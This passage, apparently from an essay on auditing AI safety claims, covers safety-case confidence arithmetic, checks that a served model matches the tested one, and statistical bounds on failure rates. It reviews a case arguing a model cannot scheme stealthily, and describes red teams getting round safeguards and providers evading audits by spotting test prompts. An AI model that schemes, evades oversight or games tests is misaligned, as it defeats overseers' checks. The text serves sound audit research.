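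The fifth step already requires more than multiplication. If 1,000 subsystems each had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. Clymer and colleagues (2024) reject this model, partly because a company that catches a failed attempt can react. Suppose it would shut everything down after the first catch, and each attempt has a 1 percent chance of succeeding and a 49 percent chance of being caught. If attempts continue until one succeeds or is caught, the chance of success is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.49), or 2 percent. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but they aren't, because a system that fails unnoticed may learn something for its next try. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that testing becomes much harder when subsystems act together, and they suggest measures such as monitoring the messages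 that AI systems send each other.

The 2025 safety case by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues partly supplies the missing unit. In its hypothetical example, a red team tries to get round the safeguards and obtain answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how much time each member needs. Experts estimate how long novices would be willing to spend on an attempt and how likely they would be to succeed. A model then converts the extra time the safeguards impose into an estimate of expected harm, such as deaths per year, with and without the assistant. Under this approach, some failures to refuse are tolerable if finding them takes so long that most people would give up. The developer can combine the effects of an imperfect filter and a slow system of account bans because both are measured in hours of delay. The weakness is that several of the numbers come from experts' opinions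 about crimes that very few people have attempted.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes an outside review, taking about four person-months, of a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that a model secretly pursuing its own aims could cause severe harm only if it had both awareness of its situation and the stealth of the most skilled humans, and that this model lacked at least one of them. The reviewers judged that the test results gave moderate support to narrow claims about the tests themselves, but that support was weak for the claim that the model lacked these abilities in actual use.

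The reviewers' most damaging objection was to the step that combined the separate assertions into the overall claim. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out millions of orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. Neither failure involved stealth, so even perfect evidence that a model lacks stealth would not show that it cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers also could not tell whether "the model" included its tools and memory, or whether DeepMind had used the safety case in its release decision.

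Feakins and colleagues argue more broadly that AI safety cases rely mostly on tests at the time of release, whereas an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and test flights are only one part of the argument. They also criticise proposals for a separate safety case for each stage, such as a model's initial training, because decisions at one stage affect the others. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, are more hopeful and think developers can already write rudimentary safety cases. But they concede that it is particularly hard to predict how these systems would cause harm, because their workings are opaque and their uses are open-ended.

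### Doubts that accumulate

Suppose an auditor is 95 percent confident that each of the seven assertions about biological weapons is true. This confidence is different from the refusal rate. If the claim requires all seven assertions and the doubts are independent, the auditor's confidence in the whole claim is 0.95^7, or about 70 percent. A more cautious method is to add the seven 5 percent doubts together, which leaves confidence of at least 65 percent. Most people would not call either figure high assurance.

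Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) met this problem in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, where they examined a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks. The claim was that a company could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its system offline within seven days, and it rested on seven judgments. To be 95 percent confident in the claim, they needed about 99.3 percent confidence in each judgment, which they thought would be extremely difficult to reach.

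Full safety cases are much larger. In *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, Diemert and Weber (2026) examined six published arguments, including one for a ventilator, and found an average of 144 claims and 110 items of evidence. If each of these 254 parts needed its own judgment, all had to hold, and they were independent of one another, 99 percent confidence in each would leave about 8 percent confidence in the whole argument.

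One reply is that the doubts about the assertions overlap. In the cyberattack example, the same staff and budget might support detection, analysis and shutdown, so if one works well the others probably do too. If we are 95 percent confident in each of seven assertions, complete overlap would raise our confidence in the whole claim from 70 to 95 percent. It couldn't go higher, because we can't be more confident in the whole claim than in any assertion it depends on.

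Another reply is that the arithmetic gives more thorough arguments lower scores. Dividing one vague step into four careful ones adds three more numbers below 1 to the multiplication. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, whose method Barrett and colleagues used, suggest raising the figures by hand to compensate, though this makes the result more subjective. A more principled answer is that splitting a step creates no new doubt, so if the original step deserved 95 percent, two independent halves should get about 97.5 percent each. This removes the penalty, but the auditor still has to justify the 95 percent.

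The most useful reply is to build a second line of defence. If the main argument has a 70 percent chance of holding, and separate controls would prevent the harm in 60 percent of the cases where it fails, the chance of avoiding the harm is 1 − (0.30 × 0.40), or 88 percent. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) uses this approach in an example safety case. Many of the doubts it lists would defeat an argument that the system lacks the ability to do harm, but they matter less because the case relies heavily on outside controls. The benefit largely disappears if both lines depend on the same faulty grader. The reviewers of DeepMind's case had a similar worry about its tests of stealth, which were less independent of each other than their number suggested.

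The reviewers who examined DeepMind's case graded the evidence in words rather than calculating, because they found the necessary probabilities too subjective. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that people can manipulate confidence figures to create an illusion of rigour. This criticism is fair, but grading seven assertions "moderate" instead of "95 percent" leaves an auditor with just as many doubts.

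The company can also claim less. For a narrow claim like the one about the 10,000 requests on list H, the auditor mainly has to confirm the version, the grader's accuracy and the rate. If these three assertions are independent and the auditor is 95 percent confident in each, the auditor can be about 86 percent confident in the whole claim, though it no longer covers other channels or any later date.

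## Is the system that was tested the system in use?

Part of the existence assertion for an AI test is that the system tested is the one customers use. The two can differ in at least seven ways: weights, numerical compression, system prompt, filters, tools, access channel and date.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a provider might save money by serving a smaller model than the one it advertises, or send requests to a differently trained version when its servers are busy. A provider can also use quantization, which compresses a trained model by storing each of its weights (the numbers that make it up) with fewer digits.

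The system prompt holds the company's standing instructions. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of X received a version of the chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt on three occasions in 2025. Two of the changes were attributed to rogue employees and the third to a bad update.

A company can also change the filters or tools without changing the model. OpenAI announced on 20 October, in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), that ChatGPT now drew on registration deadlines and voting locations compiled by an outside organisation, Democracy Works. Anyone who tested ChatGPT before that connection went live tested a different product. The product can even change during a test. Around 2 February 2026, while States United was studying answers to voters' questions for *AI and Elections*, Google AI began replacing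 written summaries with lists of links.

### The election chatbots

Shortly before the US midterm elections, a dispute arose over the access channel. McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), written for NPR, reported on a study of seven chatbots and AI search tools for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), gives the October results. Of the answers about voting logistics, 13.9 percent were wrong or outdated, and 5.9 percent contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. A third of the answers from Anthropic's Claude were wrong or outdated.

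Anthropic objected that the researchers had done part of the work through an API, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit said it had separately compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar.

Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle, because a company can give its own app instructions that a developer's request doesn't carry. But "may not have been active" doesn't specify which safeguards were missing or whether they would have corrected a registration deadline. The nonprofit's comparison is the right kind of reply, though it was internal and "comparable" could mean many things. An auditor would want the same questions sent through both channels on the same days, with each channel's errors counted separately. They would also need more than 100 answers from each channel, because with only 100, a difference between error rates of 33 and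 25 percent could easily be due to chance.

Anthropic also said that it had recently updated the default instructions on Claude.ai to improve how it handles requests for voting advice. Even a flawless earlier test of how the web version handles these requests might therefore be out of date.

### Do the outputs match?

Language models choose their words partly at random, so an auditor can't just check whether two answers are identical. Turning the randomness off doesn't solve this. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several commercial services and to their own copies of the same two small models, and the outputs never matched exactly. Differences in hardware and software were probably enough to cause the mismatches.

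Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compare whole collections of answers:

1. The auditor chooses about 25 prompts, such as the openings of Wikipedia passages for the model to continue.
2. They collect about ten continuations of each prompt from a trusted copy of the model and ten from the service.
3. For each pair of continuations of the same prompt, they count the positions where both have the same token, which is a word or a piece of one.
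4. They compute a distance from the average counts: similarity within the trusted set, plus similarity within the service's set, minus twice the similarity between the sets.
5. They shuffle all the continuations into two new sets at random, many times, and recompute the distance. If fewer than 5 percent of the shuffles give a distance as large as the original, they conclude that the sources differ.

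Suppose two continuations from the trusted copy share 20 tokens on average, as do two from the service. If a continuation from one source also shares 20 with one from the other, the distance is 20 + 20 − 40 = 0. If it shares only 14, the distance is 20 + 20 − 28 = 12. The shuffling shows whether 12 is more than chance would produce.

In simulations, this test had a median 77.4 percent chance of detecting compressed or watermarked models. Gao and colleagues then used it on 31 commercial endpoints (addresses where software can reach a model) that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

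The test is much weaker against a provider that mixes models. Cai and colleagues found that when only a fifth of the answers came from a compressed version, the test flagged the provider about as often as it would flag an honest one. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model. Asking the model what it is doesn't help much, since models may correctly state their family name but rarely their size or compression, and the provider can use a system prompt to instruct them to give another name.

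Log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each possible token, are stronger evidence. But many providers don't release them, and outsiders have no trusted copy of a closed model to check them against. The auditor can still compare a closed service with itself, through two channels or on two dates. In the election dispute, the auditor could have compared Claude's API with its web version.

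Newer tests deal with some of these weaknesses. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), which studies companies that resell access to models, also estimates the share of requests a reseller diverts to a substitute. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test of Gao and colleagues to unofficial resellers and found that one reseller's "GPT-5" gave answers statistically different from the official model's. It cautions that a pass does not certify a reseller as faithful, because the test covers only the samples examined. A pass is therefore closer to an auditor's statement that "nothing came to our attention" than to a positive opinion.

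### When an honest provider changes the settings

A difference in outputs can also have an innocent cause. The provider of a coding agent, for example, may switch off the model's step-by-step reasoning or add instructions without changing the model. In *CertClaim*, a study of such agents, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried six existing tests on honest services running the model Qwen3.5-27B. Each test gave a false alarm under at least one legitimate setting. Three of them, including the test by Gao and colleagues, gave a false alarm in every audit of a service with reasoning switched off.

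When Lu and colleagues compared services against only the default setting, false accusations based on the agents' coding behaviour rose from 23.7 to 37.0 percent on average when they used four batches of tasks instead of one. A larger sample makes any real difference easier to detect, including one the provider was entitled to introduce.

Their remedy is to write the permitted settings into the claim, in a list they call a "deployment contract". The lists in their experiments had six to nine entries. The auditor first runs the claimed model on coding tasks under every permitted setting, to learn how it normally behaves. The auditor then gives similar tasks to the service under audit, using agent software the auditor controls, and records evidence including the order in which the agent inspects, edits and tests code, how many calls it makes, and what it produces when asked for about 300 integers.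 Short questions sent outside the coding sessions give evidence that depends more directly on the weights.

Finally, the auditor checks whether any single permitted setting could explain all the evidence, and rejects the claim only if none can. If different settings were allowed to explain different kinds of evidence, a compressed model could pass by resembling the real one's coding style under one setting and its answers to short questions under another. In one test of a compressed model served under a permitted setting, the auditor caught it every time when one setting had to explain all the evidence, but only 66.7 percent of the time when a different setting could explain each kind.

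Lu and colleagues tested the method on eight claims, using 44 models. In all 18 combinations of claim, agent software and task set, the rate of false accusations was statistically compatible with their 5 percent limit. When given one substitute and one honest service, the method rated the substitute more suspicious about 99 percent of the time on average, while no earlier method reached 77 percent. It did less well on blends of the claimed model with a close relative. When a service sent about a quarter of its traffic to a cheaper model, the method detected this from one batch of tasks in 70.8 to 100 percent of audits, depending on the claim.

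The provider could also learn to recognise the audits. Given ten leaked audits, a simple text classifier identified at least 99.6 percent of those that used invented tasks, but at most 1.1 percent of those that used real problems from software projects. Auditors should therefore take their tasks from the kind of work customers send.

CertClaim checks less than a safety auditor needs to check. Many of the permitted settings use different system prompts, so a service can pass even if its instructions differ from those in the safety test. In the election dispute, Anthropic's objection was about safeguards around the model, and both channels could have used the same model. An auditor of refusals would have to limit the permitted settings to those in which someone had tested refusals.

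### Proving a random few computations

With the provider's cooperation, an auditor can get more direct evidence. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, use verifiable computation, a technique for proving that a program ran correctly without revealing its secret data. Their procedure has five steps:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to its model, a short code computed from the weights. The code doesn't reveal the weights, but the provider can't later substitute other weights without a mismatch.
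2. While answering each request, the provider records the scores the model gave to possible next tokens, and sends the user a commitment to those scores along with the answer.
3. The auditor sends requests that look like any customer's. Only after receiving an answer do they identify themselves and ask for proof.
4. The provider reruns the request on the committed model at full precision, keeping the same choice of tokens, and proves how far the recorded scores are from the recomputed ones.
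5. Small gaps are normal because computers round numbers. If too many gaps are large, the auditor flags the request.

A proof takes hundreds of times as long as an ordinary answer, so proving every request would be hopeless. But a provider that wants to save money by cheating has to cheat often, and a random sample can reveal that. Suppose it cheats on 10 percent of requests, and the check detects only 1 percent of the cheating when it examines it. Each audited request then has a 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001 chance of exposing the provider. The chance that *N* requests all miss is 0.999^*N*, and for 95 percent detection this must be no more than 0.05:

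*N* = log(0.05) / log(0.999) ≈ 3,000

The number of audited queries needed depends heavily on the rate of cheating and hardly at all on the total number of requests, as with random samples from any large population. Detecting a provider that cheats on 1 percent of requests would take about 30,000 audited queries.

The example assumes that the check never flags an honest answer. To allow for occasional false alarms, Guo and colleagues propose auditing 3,000 requests a day and rejecting the provider only if at least four are flagged. At the same detection rates, this catches the cheat on about 35 percent of days, so it takes about a week to have a 95 percent chance of catching it. In their experiments, the check's detection rate was usually above 1 percent. It detected between 1.3 and 10.3 percent of answers from compressed models and at least 42 percent of those from smaller substitutes. At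 a 42 percent detection rate, about 70 audited requests would be enough in the simple example.

With the extra record-keeping, an honest provider served at most 1 percent fewer requests. Guo and colleagues' prototype produced its proofs inside a secure enclave, a sealed-off area of a processor, although they present the method as needing no trusted hardware. Cai and colleagues suggest running the whole model in such an enclave, which reduced output by less than 3 percent in their test with 64 simultaneous requests. Users would then have to trust the chip's maker, and providers would have to adopt the hardware.

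For safety purposes, the weakest assumption is that a company would cheat only to save on computing. A company with that motive would plausibly cheat on at least 10 percent of requests. But a company could also serve a different model only for questions about pathogens. Those might be one request in 100,000, so 3,000 ordinary queries would probably include none.

### The right computation can still behave badly

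If the check succeeds, the auditor has good evidence that the provider ran the committed model on most requests. This does not show that the model behaves well, since a model that readily explains how to make nerve agents will also pass if it is the one the provider committed to and served.

The check supports a safety claim only if the safety tester examined the same model, so the test report has to include the same commitment. Even then, the commitment covers the weights but not the filters or tools around them. After the test, a company could remove the filter that had blocked dangerous requests and still produce valid proofs. It could in principle also publish commitments to its filters and system prompt, but the auditor would need a way to confirm that the company was using those filters and that prompt.

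A mismatch is also hard to interpret. Different hardware may alter the outputs slightly without changing the refusal rate, while one added sentence in the system prompt may change that rate substantially. The auditor has to repeat the behavioural test to find out whether a difference is material.

### How long the result lasts

Brundage and colleagues want an audit finding to lapse when an important condition changes, but this requires someone to notice the change. Chauvin and colleagues point out that regulators check a system once and then assume that the provider will keep serving the same model. To test this assumption cheaply, they send a service the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record the log probabilities. The log probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the researchers compare averages and use random shuffling to judge whether a shift is larger than chance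 would explain.

One study monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. At one provider, Fireworks, it found nine likely changes across 14 endpoints, or about 2.2 per endpoint per year. If changes come at random at that rate, an auditor's report on such an endpoint has about a 42 percent chance of describing a version no longer in use after three months. At another provider, Chutes, the rate was 0.8 a year, which makes the chance about 18 percent.

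Hourly monitoring by this method costs about $0.14 a year per endpoint at the prices Chauvin and colleagues used, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues. But the method needs log probabilities, and only 23 percent of the endpoints that Chauvin's team could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI models, return them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) demonstrates, on 131 endpoints, a method that needs only the text of the answers and costs a thirtieth as much as alternatives.

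With continuous checking, an auditor no longer has to guess how long a result will last. The report can state that its conclusion holds until the monitor detects a change, and the company can agree to repeat the relevant tests when that happens. Some of these changes will be harmless, because Chauvin and colleagues deliberately count changes to hardware and software as well as to the model.

The monitor can also miss important changes. A new filter that acts only on questions about pathogens would not change the reply to "x", and a monitor connected to the API would not detect new instructions in the app. The auditor therefore has to monitor the channel customers use and regularly repeat some of the original test questions there.

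## How much does a random sample of behaviour prove?

Suppose an auditor randomly samples 3,000 of the conversations people had with an assistant last month and finds no harmful answers. The rate of harmful answers may still be above zero. A system that gives a harmful answer in one conversation in 10,000 would pass this test about 74 percent of the time. The auditor can, however, calculate how high the rate would have to be for a pass to be surprising.

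### The zero-failure bound

If the failure rate is *p*, a random conversation is clean with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent ones are all clean with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. To rule out a rate of *p* with 95 percent confidence, the auditor needs enough trials to bring that probability down to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, or *n* ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − *p*)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. The answer is therefore about 3/*p*.

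| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed, 95% confidence | Clean trials needed, 99% confidence | Failures a day at this rate, with 10 million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 | 500,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 | 100 |
| 1 in a million | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 | 10 |

Going from 95 to 99 percent confidence adds only about half to the sample, but each tenfold reduction in the rate requires ten times as many trials. The size of the population has virtually no effect unless it is very small, as the PCAOB also tells auditors, so a sample of 2,995 gives about as much evidence about a billion conversations as about a million.

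The 95 percent describes the procedure. If the rate were *p* or higher, a clean run this long would occur at most one time in twenty. That does not make it 95 percent likely that the rate is below *p*, because that probability also depends on what the auditor had reason to believe before the test.

If a failure appears, the auditor needs a larger sample to support the same limit. *CORE-RL* (2026), a study of how to certify trained control policies, gives the sample sizes for a failure rate limit of 5 percent at 90 percent confidence. The auditor needs 45 trials if none fail, 77 if one fails and 105 if two fail.

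AI companies and researchers often report zero failures without giving an upper bound on the failure rate. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) give two examples in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. In one study, a version of OpenAI's o4-mini never misgraded in 2,800 runs. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, its published report on the model, gives a 0.0 percent share of samples and no attempts by the model to get round an automatic review. But "zero is not a rate", they write, and the upper bound for the 2,800 runs is about 0.11 percent, provided the runs were independent.

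### What auditors of companies accept

Auditors of company controls use the same arithmetic with much smaller samples. In the PCAOB's example, the tolerable deviation rate is 5 percent, and an auditor who finds no deviations (cases where the control failed) in 60 items may conclude that the sampling risk is acceptably low. If the true rate were 5 percent, a sample of 60 would contain no deviations 0.95^60, or 4.6 percent, of the time. An auditor who finds two or more deviations may conclude that the risk is too high.

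Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015), in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, asked sampling experts at six large accounting firms, including the Big Four, what they do in practice. The five that gave figures for tests of controls mostly worked at 90 to 95 percent confidence, planned for no deviations and set tolerable deviation rates of 5 to 10 percent. These settings give samples of 22 to 59 items. One firm sometimes went as low as 60 percent confidence.

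By this standard, an AI company that has run 3,000 clean trials has done a lot of testing. But accountants can tolerate a 5 percent rate of failed controls for reasons that don't apply to a chatbot. A failed control often does no damage, and the sample is only one of several sources of evidence about the same account.

The most important reason is that accountants check the largest items instead of sampling them. AICPA's *Audit sampling* (1983), a guide from the American accountants' professional body, describes a company that added $2 million of fixed assets in a year. Five additions for a plant expansion made up $1.6 million, and 400 small ones made up the rest. The auditor might examine all five and consider sampling only the 400. The PCAOB tells auditors to examine every item for which they cannot justify accepting any sampling risk. All six firms in the survey required or encouraged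 their staff to test every item larger than the tolerable misstatement.

A tolerable rate therefore applies only to what remains after the auditor has removed the items that could each do serious damage alone. The auditor can easily find those items in a ledger because each has an amount beside it. Nobody can sort a chatbot's answers this way before reading them, and an answer that helps somebody make a pathogen may be as short as any other.

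### Ten million conversations a day

The expected number of failures is the number of queries multiplied by the failure rate, as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) sets out. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the auditor can rule out failure rates above about 0.1 percent, which still allows up to about 10,000 failures a day at 10 million conversations a day. The true number could be far lower, but the test can't show how much lower. A system that fails once in 100,000 conversations would fail 100 times a day and still pass the test 97 percent of the time. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that events nobody observed during development are likely to become prominent in use.

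The total also depends on what counts as a failure. The stress-testing study compares three definitions: harmful answers only, harmful answers plus any others the model should have refused to give, and both plus gibberish. Ten thousand failures a day might be a disaster if only harmful answers count, but a nuisance if the total includes gibberish.

An auditor can partly imitate the accountant who pulls out the large items. Suppose a system has 10 million conversations a day, and 100 of them concern pathogens. As with Guo and colleagues' random checks of computation, a random sample of 3,000 would probably include none of these. If the auditor can separate the pathogen conversations from the rest and finds no failures in a random 299 of them, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate in this group is below 1 percent, or at most about one failure a day. Supporting the same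 limit with a sample from all conversations would take about 30 million conversations without a failure.

The saving depends on how accurately the questions are sorted. If someone disguises a question about pathogens as one about brewing, it stays in the large group, where the auditor has almost no chance of drawing it.

Engineers ran into a similar limit with software that controls aircraft. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued that testing could not feasibly establish the low failure rates that life-critical software requires. By the zero-failure bound, demonstrating a rate of one failure in a billion hours would take about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years on a single machine.

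Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made a related argument the same year. If somebody has watched a system run for a certain time without failure and knows nothing else about it, they can give only about even odds that it will run for as long again. The reasoning carries over to trials. If every failure rate from 0 to 100 percent seemed equally likely at the start, then after *n* clean trials the chance that the next *m* are also clean is

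(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1)

After 3,000 clean trials, the chance that a day of 10 million conversations will be clean is about 0.03 percent. The auditor would need about 10 million clean trials to raise that chance to 50 percent. Treating every rate as equally likely is pessimistic for a system that its makers trained to refuse, and someone with good reason to expect a low rate could start from an assumption that favours low rates. But much of their confidence would then come from that reason, and an auditor would have to examine it separately.

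Testing a chatbot is much faster than test-flying an aircraft. A company could send its own model three million short requests, but no panel of experts could read that many answers, so another model would have to grade them.

### When the grader makes mistakes

Let θ be the true failure rate. Let *s* be the grader's sensitivity, the share of real failures it flags, and let *c* be its specificity, the share of acceptable answers it passes. The share of all answers that it flags is then

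*r* = *s*θ + (1 − *c*)(1 − θ)

The first term is the real failures it catches and the second is the false alarms. Solving for the true rate gives

θ = (*r* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1)

Suppose the grader flags 2.5 percent of a large sample, catches 80 percent of real failures and passes 99 percent of acceptable answers. The corrected failure rate is (0.025 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.015 / 0.79, or about 1.9 percent.

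The auditor has to estimate *s* and *c* from answers that both people and the grader have judged. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore recommends confidence intervals that include the uncertainty from this calibration set as well as from the test itself. If the grader wrongly flagged 5 of 500 acceptable answers, its false alarm rate could plausibly be between 0.3 and 2.3 percent. The corrected failure rate in the example could then be between about 0.2 and 2.7 percent, even if the auditor knew the other two numbers exactly.

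When the grader reports no failures, the only grading errors that matter are failures it missed. If it catches a share *s* of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3/*n* to about 3/(*sn*). With 3,000 clean trials and a grader that catches 80 percent of failures, the auditor can rule out rates above 0.125 percent instead of 0.1 percent, which is a tolerable loss. If the grader catches only 1 percent of some unusual kind of failure, the bound for that kind is about 10 percent.

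Measuring sensitivity requires real failures, which are scarce in a system that rarely fails. If experts have identified 20 failures and the grader flags all of them, the zero-failure bound implies that the grader could still be missing up to 14 percent of failures. The auditor could collect more failures from a weaker model, but those may be easier for the grader to detect. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that using one calibration for several models requires justification, and that even a modest remaining bias can make the worse of two nearly tied models look better.

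### When trials resemble each other

The bound also assumes independent trials. Suppose the 3,000 requests are really 300 requests, each in ten paraphrases. If the system handles one version safely, it will probably handle the other nine safely too, so these add less information than nine new requests would. Survey statisticians make a rough allowance for this by dividing the sample size by

1 + (*k* − 1)ρ

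where *k* is the number of items in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between items in the same cluster. With ten paraphrases and a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 trials are worth about 3,000 / 5.5 = 545 independent ones. The bound rises from 0.1 to about 0.55 percent. If the paraphrases always succeed or fail together, the bound is 1 percent.

An auditor can't measure the correlation from a clean run, because there are no failures to cluster. The cautious choice is to count 300 trials. This may be too cautious, because Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that ordinary rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

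Repeating the same request helps test a different claim, that a model will never answer it harmfully. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five models without disguising them. When they took one answer to each request, always choosing the most likely next token, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of the requests. When they drew 10,000 answers to each at random, 74 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Repetition also changed which of two models looked safer.

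An auditor should treat the 74 percent with some caution, because a model graded the answers. A grader that wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 would have a 63 percent chance of making at least one such mistake over 10,000 answers to a request. But the experiment shows how much a claim such as "refuses 98 percent of requests" depends on the number of tries each request gets.

A single answer can mislead even about how a system typically answers a request. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the majority verdict over 20 answers to the same request 92.5 percent of the time. With three answers, agreement rose to 95 percent. For a claim about the average rate over many different requests, however, testing 3,000 requests once each is generally better than testing 1,000 requests three times each.

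### When to stop

The formula for *n* assumes that the auditor fixed the number of trials in advance. Suppose a company's true failure rate is 5 percent and it runs batches of 59 trials, intending to publish the first batch without a failure. Each batch has a 4.8 percent chance of being clean. Within ten batches, the company has a 39 percent chance of getting a clean one, which would appear to rule out the true rate. An auditor who sees only the clean batch cannot detect this, which is one reason to check the server logs for tests the company left out.

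Accountants do something similar on a small scale. Two of the firms that Christensen and colleagues surveyed may double the sample after a deviation and accept the control if they find no more. With a first sample of 59 and a true deviation rate of 5 percent, allowing one such extension raises the chance of wrongly accepting the control from 4.8 to 5.6 percent. An expert at another firm said the firm typically doesn't extend the sample, because it would probably find more deviations.

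A sequential test allows for repeated looks from the start. AICPA's guide already had an appendix on sequential plans for controls in 1983. Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, designed one to catch providers that overcharge. Providers bill by the token, and a model can break the same text into tokens in several ways, so a dishonest provider could report a longer version than the model produced. The auditor needs the model's token probabilities and proceeds as follows:

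1. Start with a score of 1.
2. For each answer, estimate how many tokens the model would use on average to write that text, and subtract this from the number billed. Call the difference *E*.
3. Multiply the score by 1 + λ*E*, where λ is a positive number small enough to keep the score from going below zero.
4. Accuse the provider if the score ever exceeds 20.

If the provider is honest, *E* averages zero, and the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 and cannot go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The auditor can therefore check the score after every answer and stop at any point while keeping the risk of a false accusation at or below 5 percent. In simulations, the test detected overcharging within about 70 answers and produced no false accusations in 150 audits of each of three honest providers.

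The same game can test a failure rate. To support a claim that the rate is below 5 percent, the auditor bets against the assumption that it is 5 percent or more. If the auditor stakes the whole score on each trial, a clean trial multiplies it by 1/0.95 and a failure reduces it to zero. The score passes 20 after 59 clean trials, the same number the zero-failure bound requires. If the auditor stakes only half the score each time, a clean trial multiplies it by about 1.026 and a failure halves it. The score then takes 116 trials to pass 20 if all are clean, but one failure adds about 28 trials instead of ending the test.

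### An audit of 17 claims

These tests all need a stated threshold. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original, usually expressed in phrases such as "negligible degradation", and checked whether they gave a threshold.

Singh set the protocol before analysing the claims and collected every claim that met the criteria in three defined groups of sources. Seven claims came from research papers, seven from official model cards or blogs, and three from software vendors' documents, for a total of 17. Two separate language-model sessions extracted the details, and a person resolved any differences between the results. Singh then excluded one claim because the quotation on file did not appear in its source, which left 16.

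A small test rarely finds a significant difference between two models even when one exists, so a company that finds none has not shown that the models are equivalent. In an equivalence test, the company starts by assuming that the models differ by more than some margin and needs strong enough evidence to reject that assumption. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare such a starting assumption to a legal presumption, which places the burden of proof on whoever wants to overturn it. The zero-failure bound also places the burden on the company, because the failure rate is presumed to be at least *p* until the trials make that implausible.

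The number of questions needed depends on the margin *m* and on *d*, the share of questions that exactly one of the two models gets right:

*n* = *d* × (2.4865 / *m*)²

A pair of models that differs by the full margin then has at most a 5 percent chance of passing. Two models of truly equal accuracy have about a 60 percent chance, not the 80 percent Singh describes, because the test has to rule out a difference in either direction. Raising their chance to 80 percent would take nearly 40 percent more questions. If the models disagree on 12 percent of questions and the margin is 2 percentage points, the formula gives an *n* of about 1,855. A margin of 1 point requires four times as many questions.

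Two models can disagree on many answers even when their scores are close. In one comparison, two compressed versions of the same model scored only 0.58 points apart, but the first was right and the second wrong on 9.1 percent of the questions, and the reverse was true on 8.5 percent. Across 1,707 public comparisons, the typical disagreement was about five times the typical difference in scores.

None of the 16 claims came with a margin set in advance, so Singh used 2 points for all of them. Singh could not assess five numerically, for example because the evidence appeared only as a chart without figures. Of the other 11, ten rested on evaluations that were large enough by this formula. The eleventh, from the paper that introduced the compression method GPTQ, used 1,838 questions when the formula required 2,010. The required number depends on the rate of disagreement, which no source reported,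 so Singh estimated it for each claim from similar public comparisons. A slightly lower estimate would have made the GPTQ test large enough.

Sample size was seldom the main problem at this margin, according to Singh's formula. The greater obstacle was that none of the sources released question-by-question results for the tasks its claim was about, so outsiders could not run the equivalence test. The formula gives only a minimum sample size, because it assumes that the true difference is zero. Singh does not call any of the claims false, and 16 claims are too few to describe the whole field.

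Singh also scored the same set of answers to a mathematics benchmark using two different rules for extracting the final answer from the text. The model's measured accuracy was 23.2 percent under the first rule and 56.6 percent under the second. Testing more questions would not have shown which rule was right.

### Estimating rates too low to observe

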